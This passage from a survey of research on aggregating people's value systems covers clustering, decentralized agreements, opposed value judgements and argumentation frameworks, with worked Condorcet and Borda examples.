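A single compromise ranking may represent nobody well. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* avoids this by sorting Swiss travellers into three groups, each with its own value system. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* likewise defines a society's value system as one shared understanding of what the values mean, a set of value systems based on that understanding, and an assignment of each person to one of those systems.

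Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, also let people differ about what serves a value. Each person has numerical weights for the values, a table of how well each option serves each value, and limits on how far they will compromise on either. The program links two people if their value systems differ by less than both people's limits. It then moves each person's value system towards those of the people they are linked to, while pulling it back towards the original, more strongly for values the person weights heavily. It updates the links after every step, and everyone in a connected group eventually reaches the same value system.

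The researchers used the distances between pairs of participants to set limits on how far people would compromise, rather than asking them. They took the quartiles of those distances and, for the Dutch data, the maximum.

| Limit on compromise | Groups among 876 Dutch participants | Groups among 36 European countries |
|---|---|---|
| First quartile | 45 | 11 |
| Second quartile | 8 | 2 |
| Third quartile | 3 | 1 |
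| Maximum | 1 | Not tested |

The researchers prefer the version with eight Dutch groups, because it fits people nearly as well as the version with 45 groups, many of which have only one member. The eight groups disagree sharply about policy. One ranks becoming a major energy supplier first among the six options, and another ranks it last.

One of the two European groups consists mainly of Eastern European countries, with Italy and Portugal, and leans towards religion. The other is mainly Western European and leans towards permissiveness. According to the paper, the religious group judges adoption by same-sex couples and divorce more favourably, but the figures for individual countries show the opposite, so the labels are probably swapped.

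Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues find that people are closer to their group's agreement than to the single compromise of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Some improvement is inevitable with more groups, since a group of one fits its member perfectly. The limits also protect people less than they seem to, because the program compares people's current value systems, not their original ones. A series of small steps could in principle take someone further than they were willing to go.

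Having several agreements is most useful when a society can act on more than one of them. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the municipality could adopt different energy policies in different areas if members of a group live near each other. A country with one divorce law still has to choose between the groups or find a compromise.

### When people mean different things by a value

If people all rank security first but disagree about whether it requires gun control or gun ownership, combining their rankings shows a consensus on security that doesn't exist. Abia Alonso and colleagues regard this as a basic difference between combining value systems and combining ordinary preferences. Combining value systems requires combining people's judgements of what serves each value, as well as their rankings of the values.

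Averaging those judgements works when they differ slightly but fails when they are opposed. If half of a society gives gun control a score of 1 for security and the other half gives it −1, the average is 0. That implies gun control has no bearing on security, which nobody in that society believes.

The problem can arise even without opposed views, as it does in the Dutch data. For each participant, Lera-Leri and colleagues recorded which values were relevant to which policy options. Leadership was relevant to having the municipality take the lead for 45.2% of participants, self-determination was relevant to leaving matters to residents for 39.6%, and no other combination reached 35%. Since no combination had a majority, at p = 1 no value is relevant to any option. At p = ∞, every value is relevant to every option to the same degree, 0.5. Either way, a ranking of the values can't help the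 municipality choose among the options. Only the average, at p = 2, preserves the differences in relevance.

Abia Alonso and colleagues propose two main remedies when people understand the same value in opposed ways. The builder can group people who share an understanding of the values and produce a separate result for each group. The builder can also split the value, for instance into "public security" and "personal security". Supporters of gun control would then rank public security above personal security, and opponents would do the reverse. This lets the ranking represent a disagreement that was previously hidden in the meaning of a single value.

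Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest that a city that can't afford large surveys could ask a panel of citizens to discuss and draft a shared value system, although groups are prone to conformity and polarisation. Even partial agreement can make the later calculation easier. For example, if the discussion convinces everyone that safety shouldn't come last among the three values, an odd number of citizens with strict orders can no longer produce Condorcet's cycle.

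Abia Alonso and colleagues also propose minimal decision divergence, which measures the distance between value systems by the decisions they lead to. Suppose the only decision is between a policy for freedom and a policy for safety. Dana and Farah would both choose freedom, so by this measure their rankings don't differ, and society's ranking should put freedom above safety.

This seems sensible for a single decision, but the results don't combine into one ranking. A decision between safety and equality would put safety first, one between equality and freedom would put equality first, and one between freedom and safety would put freedom first, so the three value systems together would bring back the cycle. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues say their limits on compromise implement the principle. But those limits apply to weights and judgements, and a small change in a weight can alter a decision,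 as the garbage example showed.

### Combining views about arguments

Members of a panel may express their views by saying which arguments defeat which. *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* compares two ways of combining these views. A panel can combine its members' orders of the values and then work out which attacks succeed, or it can combine the members' lists of successful attacks directly.

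The direct method can reproduce Condorcet's paradox. Suppose freedom, safety and equality each have one argument, and each argument attacks the other two. If Dana, Eric and Farah keep only the attacks that a majority considers successful, the freedom argument defeats the safety argument, which defeats the equality argument, which defeats the freedom argument. No ordering of the values could justify this result. By Arrow's theorem, any method that combines the lists and always gives a justifiable result must violate unanimity or independence, or have a dictator.

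Combining the orders of values avoids this problem but needs more information, because different orders can produce the same attacks. The paper illustrates this with three experts considering a possible ban on diesel cars. It combines their rankings using the Borda count, in which a value gets a point from each expert for every value that expert ranks below it.

| Expert | Order of values |
|---|---|
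| 1 | economic viability ≻ infrastructure ≻ fairness ≻ environment |
| 2 | economic viability ≻ environment ≻ fairness ≻ infrastructure |
| 3 | fairness ≻ environment ≻ economic viability ≻ infrastructure |

Economic viability gets 7 points, fairness 5, the environment 4 and infrastructure 2. The argument for the ban promotes the environment. The fairness argument that artisans can't afford new cars attacks it. Someone could reply that the city should subsidise electric cars, but the argument that the city can't afford any extra costs defeats that reply. The fairness argument therefore stands and defeats the argument for the ban.

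Now suppose Expert 2 has revealed only which attacks succeed. The same attacks would succeed if Expert 2 put infrastructure above fairness, so a program might reconstruct that order instead. Fairness would then get 4 points, tying with the environment. The paper requires a total order, and its rule for breaking ties puts the environment first. The attack on the ban would then fail, and the panel would support the ban, even though no expert has changed their mind about any attack.

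Allowing a tie would have prevented the reversal. An attack succeeds when the two values are tied, so the argument about artisans would have defeated the ban under either reconstruction.
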